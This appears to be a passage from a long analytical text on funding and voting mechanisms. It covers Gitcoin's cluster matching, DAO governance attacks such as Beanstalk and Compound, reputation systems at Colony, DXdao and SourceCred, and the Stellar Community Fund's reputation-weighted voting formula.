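From late 2023, Gitcoin reduced the match for donors with similar giving patterns, using a method called connection-oriented cluster matching. Expanding the original squared formula shows that the whole match comes from pairs of donors. Two people who give $1 each create a match of $2, so a hundred such people, who form 4,950 pairs, create a match of $9,900. The new method uses pairs of groups instead.

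For each pair of groups, the formula adds up a project's gifts from people who belong only to the first group, and separately those from people who belong only to the second. It multiplies the two totals and takes the square root, then adds the results for all the pairs. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who had given to the same project as a group. A donor who gives equally to two projects belongs half to each group, and their gifts count at half value in each.

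Under the published formula, the hundred accounts that gave $1 to one project and nothing else would earn that project no match, because they all belong to the same group and nobody outside the group has supported the project. An attacker can recover some of the money by having each account give another dollar, with those gifts spread evenly over fifty other projects. The raw match for the original project then rises to $2,450, about a quarter of the match under the old formula.

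The discount penalises real donors with narrow interests as well as fake ones. One manager objected that it also penalises people who independently reach the same good judgment about which projects deliver. This is a serious flaw, since a vote is supposed to detect agreement between independent people. A fan of one small project can avoid the penalty by donating to other projects, but may not care about them.

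All eight managers nevertheless thought the new method distributed money better than the old one. After its introduction, 32 of 38 rounds used it, either alone or blended with the old formula, and those 32 gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The sample is small, and Miller and Weyl helped design the method they were evaluating. Half of the managers worried that the new method would discourage participation, because a donation no longer guaranteed extra money for a favourite project. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, the new method produced at least as much overall welfare as the old one. However, the simulations covered only 25 donors and a single project with an unlimited funding pool, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a limited pool.

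A complaint about the October 2025 results shows how the checks combine. The co-founder of Recon, a software project, said it ranked fifth by money raised and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by matching funds received. An organiser replied that nine of its donations, worth about $150, were eligible for matching, and that four of those came from people who had donated only to Recon. The organiser didn't say how many of the other donors were fake. If most were real, the checks excluded much of the project's real support from the matching calculation.

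Gitcoin's published results for those rounds include no measured rate of fake accounts or of real people wrongly excluded. The organisers looked for fake donors who had passed the checks, but found that removing them made no practical difference once the discount was applied. That may mean the discount worked, or that the search missed the more convincing fakes. Gitcoin also credited the discount and the model with its strongest results to date "in terms of legitimacy and trust" in an earlier 2025 round, but that doesn't show how many real people lost their influence. Gitcoin could measure this by interviewing a random sample of rejected donors by video and publishing how many were genuine.

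### Gitcoin's rounds in 2026

Even a few fake donors would be worthwhile because small donations direct much larger sums. According to Gitcoin, about 1,286 people gave $36,657 in the two quadratic funding rounds of October 2025 and directed a $300,000 matching pool, or about $8 for each dollar donated. Human Passport was a candidate in one of the rounds, attracted the most donors and received the maximum match of $10,000. Nothing in the results suggests that it favoured itself, but a company that helps to decide whose donations count shouldn't compete for the matching money.

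By then Gitcoin was relying less on quadratic funding. It had closed its own grants software in May 2025 and handed the quadratic rounds to Giveth, another donation platform. Quadratic funding became one of six methods in Gitcoin's October programme, alongside expert evaluation and prediction markets. Organisers concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Donors can readily recognise an app they use but not the code library that keeps it running, and a better identity check wouldn't change that.

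At the end of 2025, Gitcoin (2025) reported that it had shut its main business unit, had $17 million left and employed two people full-time. It planned another round to pilot a new strategy of investing in promising projects as well as giving them grants. Quadratic funding continued on Giveth, which published the results of an Ethereum security round in May 2026. The round's matching pool of 637 ether was a record, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026).

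## DAOs that vote by money or by earned reputation

Many DAOs use token voting, which gives one vote to each tradable token rather than to each person, so holders can't gain votes by opening fake accounts. But anyone with enough money can buy votes. Some DAOs have therefore replaced voting tokens with non-transferable reputation points, which members earn through contributions or conduct.

### How a DAO decides

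A DAO keeps its money in smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Someone posts a proposal, often after discussing it on a forum, and token holders vote on it directly or through delegates. The proposal passes if more votes are for than against and the total reaches a required minimum, called the quorum. A proposal can include the code for a payment, so in many DAOs winning the vote is enough to move the money.

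Suppose a DAO has a million tokens trading at $10 each and a treasury of $6 million. If every holder votes, an attacker needs just over half the tokens, which cost about $5 million, to send themselves the whole treasury. If the holders of only 50,000 tokens vote, the attacker can outvote them for about $500,000, as long as the total number of votes reaches the quorum. Buying that many tokens would push up their price, and they might be worthless after the theft, but the attacker would still make a large profit. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on DAOs, notes that such takeovers are most attractive when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the voting tokens.

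### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

The attacker doesn't need to be rich, because they can borrow the money through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction fails, so the lender can safely lend huge sums to a stranger.

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Its procedure for emergency repairs let a two-thirds majority enact a proposal after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine, with its real function hidden in the code, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). On 17 April, after the wait, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loan. *SoK* reports damage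 of about $182 million and a profit for the attacker of about $76 million.

Beanstalk's 24-hour wait gave members time to read the proposal but no warning of the takeover, because the attacker needed no votes until the wait was over and newly acquired tokens counted immediately. Counting only tokens held since before the proposal would have prevented the flash loan attack. Beanstalk instead added a group of human signers, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).

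### Bought votes at Compound

Compound, a lending service, faced a slower attempt in 2024. A large investor known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted to move 5% of Compound's own tokens into an investment scheme it had designed. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) dates the first attempt to early May. In late July, token holders voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to allocate 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, to the scheme. The margin was 48,555 tokens, worth about $2.3 million at that price. Critics said the group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*.

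Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, told The Defiant that the plan lacked adequate protections and looked like "a malicious attempt to steal funds" (*Compound community accuses notorious whale of engineering governance attack*). The Golden Boys presented it as a way for token holders to earn a return. Unlike the Beanstalk attacker, they campaigned in public for months and held their tokens for longer than a single transaction. If votes are for sale, it's hard to fault the group for buying them. The stronger complaint is about the control they would have had over the money. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that only 57 addresses voted and that the two sides reached a truce within two days. Under the truce, the group dropped the proposal before the transfer took place.

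### How few people decide

Small numbers of voters can decide matters in many other DAOs too. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 DAOs, 52 of which had data on delegates. In those 52, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%. These percentages leave out tokens whose holders never delegated them. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone, though that delegate could still lose if others voted against.

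Ownership is concentrated too. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and found that the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. In the 36 DAOs that require registration before voting, holders had registered an average of only 21% of the eligible tokens. Some large holders are exchanges that keep tokens for thousands of customers. *Who to regulate?* (Born, Gati and colleagues), a European Central Bank study of four large DAOs, couldn't separate those tokens from the exchanges' own, or identify about a third of the top voters.

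Some DAOs try to stop attackers from buying votes for a day by making voters lock up their tokens for anything from a week to four years. A voter who harms the DAO then can't sell before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found no attacks using bought tokens among the DAOs that did this. But many investors didn't want to lock up their money, so they turned to intermediaries such as Convex, which locks an investor's tokens, keeps the votes and issues a substitute token that the investor can sell at any time. Thousands of investors have handed their votes to Convex this way, and it now controls 53% of the votes in Curve, a large currency exchange.

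### Colony's fading reputation

Colony, which offers software for running DAOs, uses reputation that members can't sell. Its blog post *Empowering Decentralized Meritocracy* argues that a sufficiently detailed reputation system can create "a true meritocracy" on the blockchain. The idea resembles Mill's use of occupation as evidence of competence, except that the evidence comes from work done for the group.

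A Colony organisation is divided into teams, also called domains. When a team pays a member in the organisation's internal token, the member also earns reputation in that team and in the larger teams above it. In an example from Colony's documentation, a payment for backend programming earns reputation in Backend, in Development and in the organisation as a whole. It earns none in Design, so the programmer gains no extra say over design decisions such as the choice of logo.

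In Colony, most decisions go ahead without a vote unless somebody objects. To object, a member needs reputation and must also stake some internal tokens, so money still matters. If another member stakes tokens on the other side, the matter goes to a vote, weighted by reputation in the relevant area.

Reputation halves about every three and a half months. After t months, the share of the original points that remains is:

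share left = 2^(−t/3.5)

Suppose a founder starts with 10,000 points and does no more paid work, while a newcomer earns 100 points a month.

| Time | Founder | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 0 |
| After 6 months | 3,048 | 387 |
| After 12 months | 929 | 505 |
| After 15 months | 513 | 528 |

Without decay, the newcomer would need more than eight years to catch up. With decay, a steady worker's score levels off at about 557 points, where the points lost each month equal the points earned. Decay directly counters entrenchment, but it also lowers the scores of people who stop work for good reasons. Someone who takes six months of parental leave returns with 30% of their former reputation, although they know as much about the project as before.

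Decay also does little to limit the founders' power if they decide who gets paid work. The creator of a Colony organisation chooses who receives the first tokens and reputation, and those people can keep approving payments to one another. Few organisations ever used Colony, so there is little evidence about how often this happens. DAOstack, a rival platform where members also voted with non-transferable points, left a much fuller record.

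### DXdao's first voters

DXdao was the most active organisation on DAOstack. It launched in 2019 to run DutchX, a system for trading cryptocurrencies, and later built other financial products. Its members voted with points called REP. Bonding Curve Research Group's *DXDao* records how it allocated the first million:

| How people got REP | REP |
|---|---|
| Trading on DutchX and registering tokens linked to it | 500,000 |
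| Locking up other approved tokens | 300,000 |
| Bidding in auctions | 100,000 |
| Locking up ether, the currency of Ethereum | 80,000 |
| Kept back for DXdao to award later | 20,000 |

The score for locked tokens was the amount locked, multiplied by the number of days and the price of the token. Somebody who locked $100,000 got ten times as much as somebody who locked $10,000 for the same period. Nobody could sell REP afterwards, but 98% of the original supply had gone to people for what they owned, traded or bid, rather than for merit. Gnosis, the company that developed the technology, took no part in the distribution, which kept it from becoming the dominant voter.

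People could later earn REP by working. DXdao's *Reputation Based Governance* offered full-time contributors 0.1667% of the REP for each month of work, up to 4%, which took two years to reach. Members could also nominate someone for a 0.1% increase for a smaller contribution, such as joining forum discussions. Each increase required a proposal and a vote.

Contributors probably gained considerable weight this way. Pahari and colleagues found that the total supply had reached 2.53 million REP. If the first recipients had earned nothing more, their combined share would have fallen from 98% to about 39%. But early holders who also worked for DXdao may have received some of the new REP, so the growth in supply isn't enough to determine how much power moved to newcomers. The number of addresses had grown from 399 to only 489.

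Davó, Arroyo and colleagues found in *The rise and fall of DAOstack* that 16 of the 489 members ended up with a majority of the REP and that only 27% had ever voted. The average proposal drew votes from 0.8% of members, which is four or five people. Turnout was low partly because members faced 2,356 proposals in about four years, or roughly fifty a month.

DAOstack let such small groups decide by "boosting" some proposals. Anyone could bet on whether a proposal would pass, and if the bets in favour were high enough, it needed only more votes for than against, rather than support from half of all voting power. The designers hoped independent bettors would pick out the proposals that members wanted. Across DAOstack, however, members placed 83% of the bets on their own organisations' proposals, and nearly a third of proposals received bets from the people who had written them. Members couldn't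 buy REP on a market, but they could use money to reduce the number of votes a proposal needed, and Davó and colleagues conclude that this helped wealthier members speed up their own plans.

### DXdao's treasury dispute

In May 2020 DXdao began selling a second token, DXD, to raise money. DXD was tradable and gave its holders a financial interest in the project, while REP holders controlled the treasury. This separated the people who made decisions from many of those who would lose money if the decisions were bad. Some people held both tokens, but they didn't need one to own the other.

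DXD soon traded well below the value of the assets behind it. DXdao spent part of its treasury buying back more than 15,000 DXD, but this didn't settle what investors were entitled to. In September 2022 the agenda for a DXdao business meeting still included the question "What are the end goals of DXdao?" A redesign draft, *Solution Requirements*, listed as a basic problem that REP holders had no incentive to govern well. It proposed requiring members to hold both REP and DXD to have any voting power, and making that power decay over time. This would restore some of the link between votes and money that REP had been designed to break.

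That December, *Approve New DXD Token Model*, by caneyfork.eth, proposed a better deal for investors. DXdao would promise to buy DXD at a minimum price of 70% of its share of the treasury, and would offer some holders up to 100% if they waited two years. At least 6% of the treasury would still go to products and operations over a year. DXD holders, who stood to gain a lot from the plan, approved it with 9,320 tokens in favour and none against. DXdao also approved it and, according to a follow-up proposal in 2023, had since taken back another 9,500 DXD through purchases and redemptions.

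The agreement didn't save the organisation, whose members voted in April 2023 to stop using DAOstack. The platform's last DAO disbanded the following month. As with Proof of Humanity's split, a more accurate score wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because investors and contributors wanted different things from the same treasury.

Token voting doesn't remove that conflict, but it gives investors a more direct way to win. In May 2026, holders of GNO, the token of GnosisDAO, voted on whether to let people exchange their tokens for a share of the DAO's $223 million treasury. The Defiant's *Gnosis treasury redemption vote swings as whale counters cofounder* reported that the treasury held about $170 for each eligible token, while the token traded near $132. A co-founder's vote put the opponents ahead, then a vote from one wallet with 67,000 GNO put the supporters back ahead. A large GNO investor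 could change the result alone, without having to negotiate as DXD investors did with REP holders.

### SourceCred and rewards for being noticed

Colony and DXdao relied on people to approve rewards. SourceCred automated much of that judgment. It collected activity from code repositories, forums and chat services, and built a network linking people to their contributions and to other people's reactions. An algorithm based on PageRank then gave each contributor a score called Cred. Communities used Cred mainly to divide payments in a token called Grain.

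SourceCred's *How Cred Works* describes Cred as flowing through the network, with a fixed proportion returning to a central source at each step. The higher that proportion, the more Cred stays close to the contributions that first generated it, and the less reaches the people whose earlier work those contributions depended on. Each community also chose how much different activities counted, so the automatic score still depended on people's opinions about, for example, whether a forum post deserved as much credit as a code change.

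In a community that counts reactions, someone who starts a popular argument can earn more than a maintainer who does essential work that nobody discusses. Geo Web, a project that used SourceCred, told its members that a question on its chat server could earn Cred if it "sparks a response". Its two administrators adjusted the weights over time to deal with anomalies and "gaming of the system". This may have improved the scores, but it also meant that members had to trust two people instead of an impartial formula.

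Wealth also played a role in SourceCred, where sponsors could buy Grain and use it to influence Cred scores, according to the project's introduction to its software. Changes to the code stopped in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so SourceCred never became the lasting alternative to token voting that its supporters had hoped for. Gaming may have driven communities away, but the project could also have run short of money or developers.

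### Does earned reputation cure rule by wealth?

Supporters of earned reputation often claim that it prevents takeovers. DAO Governance Framework's *51% attack* argues that if nobody can purchase REP, the only way to gain a majority is to "outcompete the rest of the DAO by working". DXdao's rules let each contributor earn at most 4% of reputation through paid work, so an attacker would have needed at least 13 full-time contributors for two years, and existing members would have had to approve their rewards. Nobody could have borrowed the votes for a few seconds, as at Beanstalk, or bought them on an exchange, as at Compound.

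But it might be cheaper for an attacker to pay some of the 16 people who already had a majority than to earn a new one, or to win a boosted proposal on which only five members would otherwise vote. A contributor could also sell the private key to the account that holds the reputation, or keep the key and rent out the votes. The operators in Idena showed that people will let others control accounts that they can't easily sell. Davó and colleagues don't report such a trade at DXdao, but a private payment for a vote might leave no public trace.

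Influence gained through early wealth can also last. DXdao reduced an inactive member's share only by giving new REP to others, so someone who did nothing after 2019 would still have had about 40% of their original share when the supply reached 2.53 million. Under Colony's decay rule, the same person's points would have fallen to 9% of the original number in one year. Some projects don't try to separate reputation from wealth. For example, GoodDollar, a basic-income project, distributes "reputation" in proportion to the money people stake.

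Where reputation does depend on contributions, existing members still decide which contributions count. DAOstack's designers wanted to reward completed tasks, active engagement and voting in line with the community's values. A member who often disagrees could then earn less voting power, much as villagers in Xinqi can lose points for criticism. One DXdao member told Davó and colleagues that when you propose an increase in your own reputation, "you need to ask people to vote for it", and called the process painful. Such a system rewards people who are good at asking for support as well as those who do good work.

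Contributors can have financial interests too. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites evidence that proposal managers earned 9.5% more than the market through insider trading. Giving the most active members more votes could increase their power to profit this way, unless the DAO also restricted their trading.

DAOstack's other organisations show that earned reputation doesn't always produce the same degree of inequality:

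| Organisation | Members | Members needed for a majority | Share who ever voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXdao | 489 | 16 | 27% |
| Genesis Alpha | 268 | 62 | 48% |
| necDAO | 140 | 5 | 28% |
| PrimeDAO | 95 | 18 | 5% |

It took more than ten people to form a majority in DXdao, so by that measure it was slightly less concentrated than most of the token-voting DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied. Genesis Alpha was far more equal, but it disbanded in 2020 after its participants and the DAOstack team disagreed about its aims. Larger DAOs on the platform tended to be more unequal, but with so few organisations it's hard to separate the effect of size from differences in how they first distributed reputation.

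Davó and colleagues recommend reputation that decays over time, along with identity checks that would let a DAO switch to one person, one vote for particular proposals. Equal votes could protect the decisions in which contributors have the strongest conflicts of interest, such as those about their own pay. However, if the members with the most reputation choose which proposals get an equal vote, they can keep control of these decisions.

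## The Stellar Community Fund's reputation formula

The Stellar Community Fund gives grants to teams that build software on Stellar, a blockchain. Members vote on applications, and since October 2023 a formula based on earned reputation has set each member's voting weight. The Stellar Development Foundation, which runs the fund, designed the formula with BlockScience, a research firm. The fund's *Neural Quorum Governance*, named after the system, lists fair voting weights and easier entry for newcomers among its aims. The word "neural" is misleading because the formula adds up four numbers using settings that people choose and does not learn from data.

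The fund turned to reputation after other methods had failed. In the final vote of its fifth round, in 2020, 4,058 of 4,137 accounts were fake, according to the Stellar Community Fund's *History of SCF*. The fund then tried quadratic voting with text-message checks, but only 310 of 491 votes were valid. The genuine voters spent an average of 90 seconds on their choices, and many put all their credits on one project, so the organisers suspected they were backing friends. Hand-picking about 50 voters dealt with the fake accounts but left the decisions to very few people. Between 18 and 31 voted in each of the six rounds before the fund introduced the formula.

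### Points for roles

The Stellar Community Fund's *Components & Parameters*, part of its public handbook, sets out the inputs in two layers. The second layer contains only voting history, so the calculation comes down to addition:

voting weight = role points + trust score + vote quality + voting history

Role points depend mainly on a member's tier. A Pathfinder gets 1 point, a Navigator 2 and a Pilot 3. Members get another point for each of several other roles, such as running a project the fund has paid for, moderating the chat server or working at the foundation. Regional ambassadors get half a point.

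Anyone can become a Pathfinder by completing enough online training tasks, but Pathfinders must delegate their votes rather than vote directly. According to the Stellar Community Fund's *How to Become Verified*, promotion to Navigator requires ranking in roughly the top third by voting power and getting approval from five Navigators or Pilots. Promotion to Pilot requires ranking in the top sixth and getting approval from five Pilots. A single vote against the candidate blocks either promotion. Foundation employees who have served as delegates can skip these steps.

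These rules can clearly entrench existing members, because a high weight helps a member get promoted, promotion adds another point, and one existing member can block an application until the next review. The fund does limit how long members can rely on past achievements, by downgrading anyone whose weight stays below their tier's threshold for three rounds in a row. The point for running a funded project is harder to defend, since it gives grant recipients more say over later grants, including grants to their competitors.

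### The trust graph

Each member can list other members they trust. The fund runs PageRank on these lists with a damping factor of 0.85, then rescales the results so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. The scores of 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05 in the earlier three-person example would become 1, 0.95 and 0. The top-ranked member always gets a 1, even if the members barely know each other.

The fund then adds a bonus. It treats the top 10% of members as highly trusted, and everyone on a highly trusted member's list receives 15% of that member's score. For example, an endorsement from a highly trusted member with a score of 0.8 adds 0.12. This can help a newcomer who has only one such endorsement. Endorsements from other members earn no bonus, however many there are.

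Everyone a member trusts receives the full bonus, whereas PageRank splits the member's endorsement among them. A member with a score of 1 who trusts a hundred people adds 15 points in total to their scores, the same total that five Pilots get for their tier. If ten highly trusted members with scores of 0.6 all trust each other, each gains 0.81. The original design kept trust scores between 0 and 1. The Stellar Community Fund acknowledges that the bonus can push scores above 1 and considers this desirable because it gives trust more influence. Tournesol, a recommendation project, uses a capped version of the trust calculation.

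The underlying PageRank also lets pairs of members raise their scores by endorsing each other. In BlockScience and SDF's *Specification* (2023), the designers spread the random restarts evenly over all members instead of sending them to chosen seeds. They picked this version because it was simple and familiar, and they expected to replace it. Fake accounts could also exploit the weakness to mutual endorsements if the calculation includes the lowest tier, Verified, which requires little more than a linked social media account and a digital wallet.

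### The penalty for losing trust

A sudden loss of trust triggers a further cut. If D is a member's current trust score as a percentage of the previous round's, the fund multiplies the current score by:

multiplier (%) = 30 + 70 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (D − 70)))^(1/3)

A fall to 80% of the earlier score has little extra effect, because the multiplier is still 97%. A fall to 60% gives a multiplier of 64%, so a member who drops from 1.0 to 0.6 ends up with 0.38.

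The formula can produce such a fall even when nobody withdraws any trust, though the fund assumes it happens only when several members stop trusting someone who has broken the code of conduct. Suppose a newcomer has only one endorser, who is outside the top 10% and trusts five people. If the endorser adds five more, the newcomer's score roughly halves because the endorser's support is split among twice as many people. The multiplier then cuts the result by about half, leaving less than a quarter of the original score.

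The penalty affects powerful members much less. A Pilot with 3 points for the tier, 1 for trust and 1 for voting history has a weight of 5. If trust falls to 0.38, the weight falls only to 4.38, a loss of 12%. The published formula also compares the two latest scores before any penalty, so the Pilot's trust would rise back to 0.6 in the following round. Losing the Pilot role is the larger punishment, but it requires three rounds below the threshold or, in serious cases, a decision by at least five Pilots.

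### Turning up to vote

The voting history score rewards recent participation. Each round a member took part in counts for up to 1 point, and the value fades with age. With the settings in the handbook, a round from ten rounds ago counts for about 0.84 and one from thirteen rounds ago for about 0.47. The fund multiplies this by the share of decisions on which the member voted yes or no rather than delegating, with a minimum of 30%. It then adds up the rounds to get a total, S, and converts it into a score:

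voting history = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 5)))

Five recent rounds of active voting give a score of 0.5, and eight give about 0.95. The score can never exceed 1, so someone who has voted for years scores barely higher than someone who has voted in the last eight rounds. The designers chose curves that level off in this way to limit insiders' power. In May 2024, Stellar and BlockScience's *Stellar <> BSci Sync Notes* (2024) described veterans' advantage over new members as "the problem we need to solve".

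The curve solves only part of the problem, because role points don't fade while a member keeps the role, and the trust bonus has no cap. It also helps Pathfinders very little. They can only delegate, so each round counts at 30%, and even a Pathfinder who delegated in every round would level off at around 0.3. Navigators and Pilots can earn the full score by voting yes on everything, though they may lose points for vote quality.

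### Scoring voters by how their choices turn out

Vote quality is the input that comes closest to the competence weights proposed for epistocracy. It judges voters on results instead of their education or reputation. For every funded project a member has actively supported since round 30, the fund adds or subtracts points:

| What happened to the project | Points |
|---|---|
| Launched on Stellar within six months | +0.3 |
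| Launched later | +0.1 |
| Not launched after six months, but on the test network | −0.1 |
| Not launched after six months, with only a basic version | −0.2 |
| Not launched after six months, still at the initial award stage | −0.3 |

This gives members a reason to read applications carefully, but it also rewards them for supporting more projects. A member who supports 50 funded projects, of which 60% launch on time and the rest never get past the first stage, gains 3 points. A member who supports ten, of which 80% launch on time, gains 1.8. The formula therefore gives more weight to the less accurate voter. If the two voted independently, the ideal weights would be about 0.41 for the first member and 1.39 for the second.

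The published rule sets no maximum for vote quality, and points can build up quickly. The fund paid for 44 new projects in rounds 35 and 36, according to the Stellar Development Foundation's *Quarterly Report* (2025). At the same 60% success rate, a member who backed all 44 would gain 2.6 points, nearly as many as a Pilot gets for holding that role.

Members also get no credit for opposing a project that goes on to fail. In May 2023, the designers discussed rewarding correct "no" votes, but the published rule counts only support. The fund may never learn whether critics of a rejected project were right, but it could score "no" votes on funded projects by their results.

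A project can also launch on time without being useful. A simple app that nobody uses can earn its supporters 0.3 points, while a valuable piece of infrastructure that takes nine months lowers their scores by up to 0.3 at first and eventually earns them 0.1. A member who wants more weight therefore has a reason to support easy projects. Anke Liu, who has led the fund and co-designed the voting system, explains in *Introducing SCF 7.0* that in 2026 the fund made the final payment depend on a product being ready for real users. This change may have reduced the problem.

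### An established member compared with a newcomer

For example, an established Pilot might also run a funded project and have a rescaled PageRank score of 0.6. Four highly trusted members, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, trust her. She has voted actively in the last eight rounds. Of the funded projects she supported, five launched on time, two reached only the test network and one stalled at the first stage.

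The newcomer is a Pathfinder who has delegated once. He has a rescaled PageRank score of 0.05 and one highly trusted endorser, whose score is 0.8.

| Input | Established Pilot | New Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 3 + 1 = 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust | 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 |
| Voting history | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Vote quality | 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.00 | 0 |
| **Voting weight** | **7.03** | **1.18** |

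The Pilot has about six times the newcomer's weight. Under the original tallying rules in BlockScience and SDF's *Specification* (2023), a yes vote adds the member's weight to a project's total, a no vote subtracts it, and an abstention changes nothing. If she voted no and five such newcomers voted yes, their votes would sum to less than zero, and a sixth newcomer's yes would bring the sum just above zero.

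The Stellar Community Fund calls the trust graph "currently the main attributor of voting power", but its own figures make this doubtful. Trust supplies only about 15% of the weight in both examples, while roles supply 57% of the Pilot's and 85% of the newcomer's. Even a member with a perfect PageRank score would need more than 2 points in bonuses for trust to outweigh the 3 points for being a Pilot. Those bonuses would require endorsements from at least 14 highly trusted members, even if each of them also had a perfect score. A few very well-known people might get that many endorsements.

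The statement fits the original design better. In its 2023 design notes, BlockScience set the tier points at only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while trust ranged from 0 to 1. The fund has since made the tier points ten times larger. The trust graph is not the main source of a typical member's weight, although the fund could reply that Navigators and Pilots need their peers' approval, so their tier points also reflect trust. Trust might also explain much of the difference between two Pilots, who both get 3 tier points.

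### Delegating to a group

Members who don't want to judge every project can delegate to a group, which the fund calls a quorum. They choose 6 to 15 delegates, all of them Pilots. If at least five delegates vote and enough of them agree, the member's full weight goes to the side those delegates favour. Otherwise the member abstains. In the fund's example, Alice picks seven delegates, five vote yes and two vote no, and the system counts Alice's vote as yes.

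Each delegate's vote counts equally within the group, so a delegate with a very high weight can't dominate it. BlockScience also wanted to spare members from tracking everybody's voting power. Delegates can't pass the decision on to somebody else, which makes it easier to hold them responsible.

Delegation in the first version often failed to produce a vote. BlockScience and SDF's *Implementation Instructions* (2023) required at least three of a group's five members to take part. Many of the people chosen had delegated their own votes, and there were many abstentions. In 2024 the team aimed to turn 75% of delegations into votes. The fund later began selecting delegates in advance each quarter and relaxed the thresholds. It reports that this "significantly improved" the results but gives no success rate.

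The current rules favour members who choose a long list of delegates. If delegates vote independently and each takes part 80% of the time, a group of six has a 66% chance of reaching five votes, while a group of fifteen has a chance of over 99%. The required level of agreement has also varied between 51% and 67% in recent rounds, depending on the number of abstentions. If 13 delegates split 8 to 5 in favour, the members who chose them count as voting yes at the lower threshold and as abstaining at the higher one. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore change the result without changing anyone's score.

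Delegation could matter more than the differences between individual scores. The Stellar Community Fund's *Governance* lists 471 Pathfinders, 102 Navigators and 78 Pilots. If they all took part, the Pathfinders would have 471 tier points and the other two groups 438 combined. The Pathfinders would have to delegate all of theirs, and the fund selects only 11 to 13 community delegates, along with some foundation employees, for the track that holds a public vote. If most Pathfinders chose the same people, a majority of that panel could control about half of all tier points. The designers suggested in May 2024 limiting delegated votes to half of the total, but the published settings include no such limit.

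### What is known about the results

About 40 people voted in round 25, which ended in April 2024, compared with at most 31 in any of the six rounds before the new system. Pathfinders had just gained the right to delegate, so the increase may have come largely from letting more people take part rather than from the weights. The fund now has 651 members who can vote or delegate, but that figure doesn't show how many do.

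There is also little information about how voting power is distributed. In November 2023 the designers noted that a Stellar expert had the highest weight, twice that of the next person. They thought the system was working as intended and seemed to reflect community sentiment, but they based this mostly on the results looking right, since they didn't present an independent measure of that sentiment.

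The designers also had trouble reproducing the results. In February 2024, BlockScience's simulations didn't match the working system. By June, the individual scores seemed to agree, but the delegation outcomes still differed. Publishing a formula makes a system easier to check only if outsiders can also get the data and reproduce the count.

No one has published an evaluation of whether the formula chooses better projects than equal votes would. A useful first test would be to recount past rounds with equal weights, see which decisions change, and compare how the affected projects turned out. Liu (August 2026) wrote in *Welcome to Quorum & Consequence* that she was finishing a retrospective on nearly three years and more than twenty rounds of the system, which would cover what surprised her and what she would do differently. The fund as a whole has awarded more than $38 million to over 500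 startups, but that total doesn't show what the weights contributed.

It is also unclear how far the vote binds the fund. Early in 2023 the fund made its votes advisory because it didn't trust the old method to pick the right projects. When the formula launched, Liu (2023) said in *Stellar Community Fund* that the vote would remain advisory at first and that the fund aimed to rely on it fully by mid-2024. By August 2025 the Stellar Community Fund (2025) was telling applicants that those who passed the vote would hear about receiving their award.

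The 2026 rules differ on whether the community vote is final. Liu's announcement says it is in the Open Track, which is for teams building something new, but the Stellar Community Fund's *Build Award*, updated that January, states only that the vote "helps guide final funding decisions". Panels decide the other two tracks without a community vote, so Liu's later claim that the system has governed "every SCF funding decision" is too broad. Even in the Open Track, the foundation screens applications and a panel reviews them before members vote, so the weights affect only the choice among projects that reach the vote.

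### Using the scores elsewhere

The fund already uses the scores to choose its delegates. Under its *Quarterly Governance Process*, once a track has its minimum number of delegates, further candidates need at least 2.5% of the track's total voting weight. Reputation can therefore also lead to paid work, since community delegates earn $200 for helping to plan the quarter and $20 for each application they review, paid in Stellar's currency.

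The scores also affect grants for public goods, such as shared software tools. According to the Stellar Community Fund's *Official Rules*, only Pilots could vote on these grants in 2025, and a result counted only if voters represented at least 18.2% of the total score. The fund's *2026 Q2 Award Round* describes plans to add expert reviews and data on how widely people use each project. It also sets a target of at least 30 voters and promises a public review afterwards.

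Plans for later rounds give reputation a smaller role. The Stellar Community Fund's *Working Group Consensus* proposes basing half of each funding decision on usage and reliability data, 30% on experts and 20% on the reputation-weighted vote. This would protect useful but little-known software from losing to more popular projects, although project teams could then try to inflate their usage figures. The group also suggested giving people reputation for reporting valid problems with a project, which would add another kind of conduct to the same score.

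A $150,000 project backed by the Stellar Community Fund includes plans to record each Pilot's score on the blockchain as a non-transferable token. Other Stellar projects could then use the token as a sign of trust. One security service already checks whether people are Pilots before accepting their audit reports. But a Pilot may have earned the role by voting regularly and making friends, neither of which shows an ability to find flaws in code. More visible scores could also help vote buyers find the most valuable votes. In 2023, BlockScience worried about bribery and preferred that delegates not know how much voting power depended on them.

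## X's Community Notes: earning the right to write and rate

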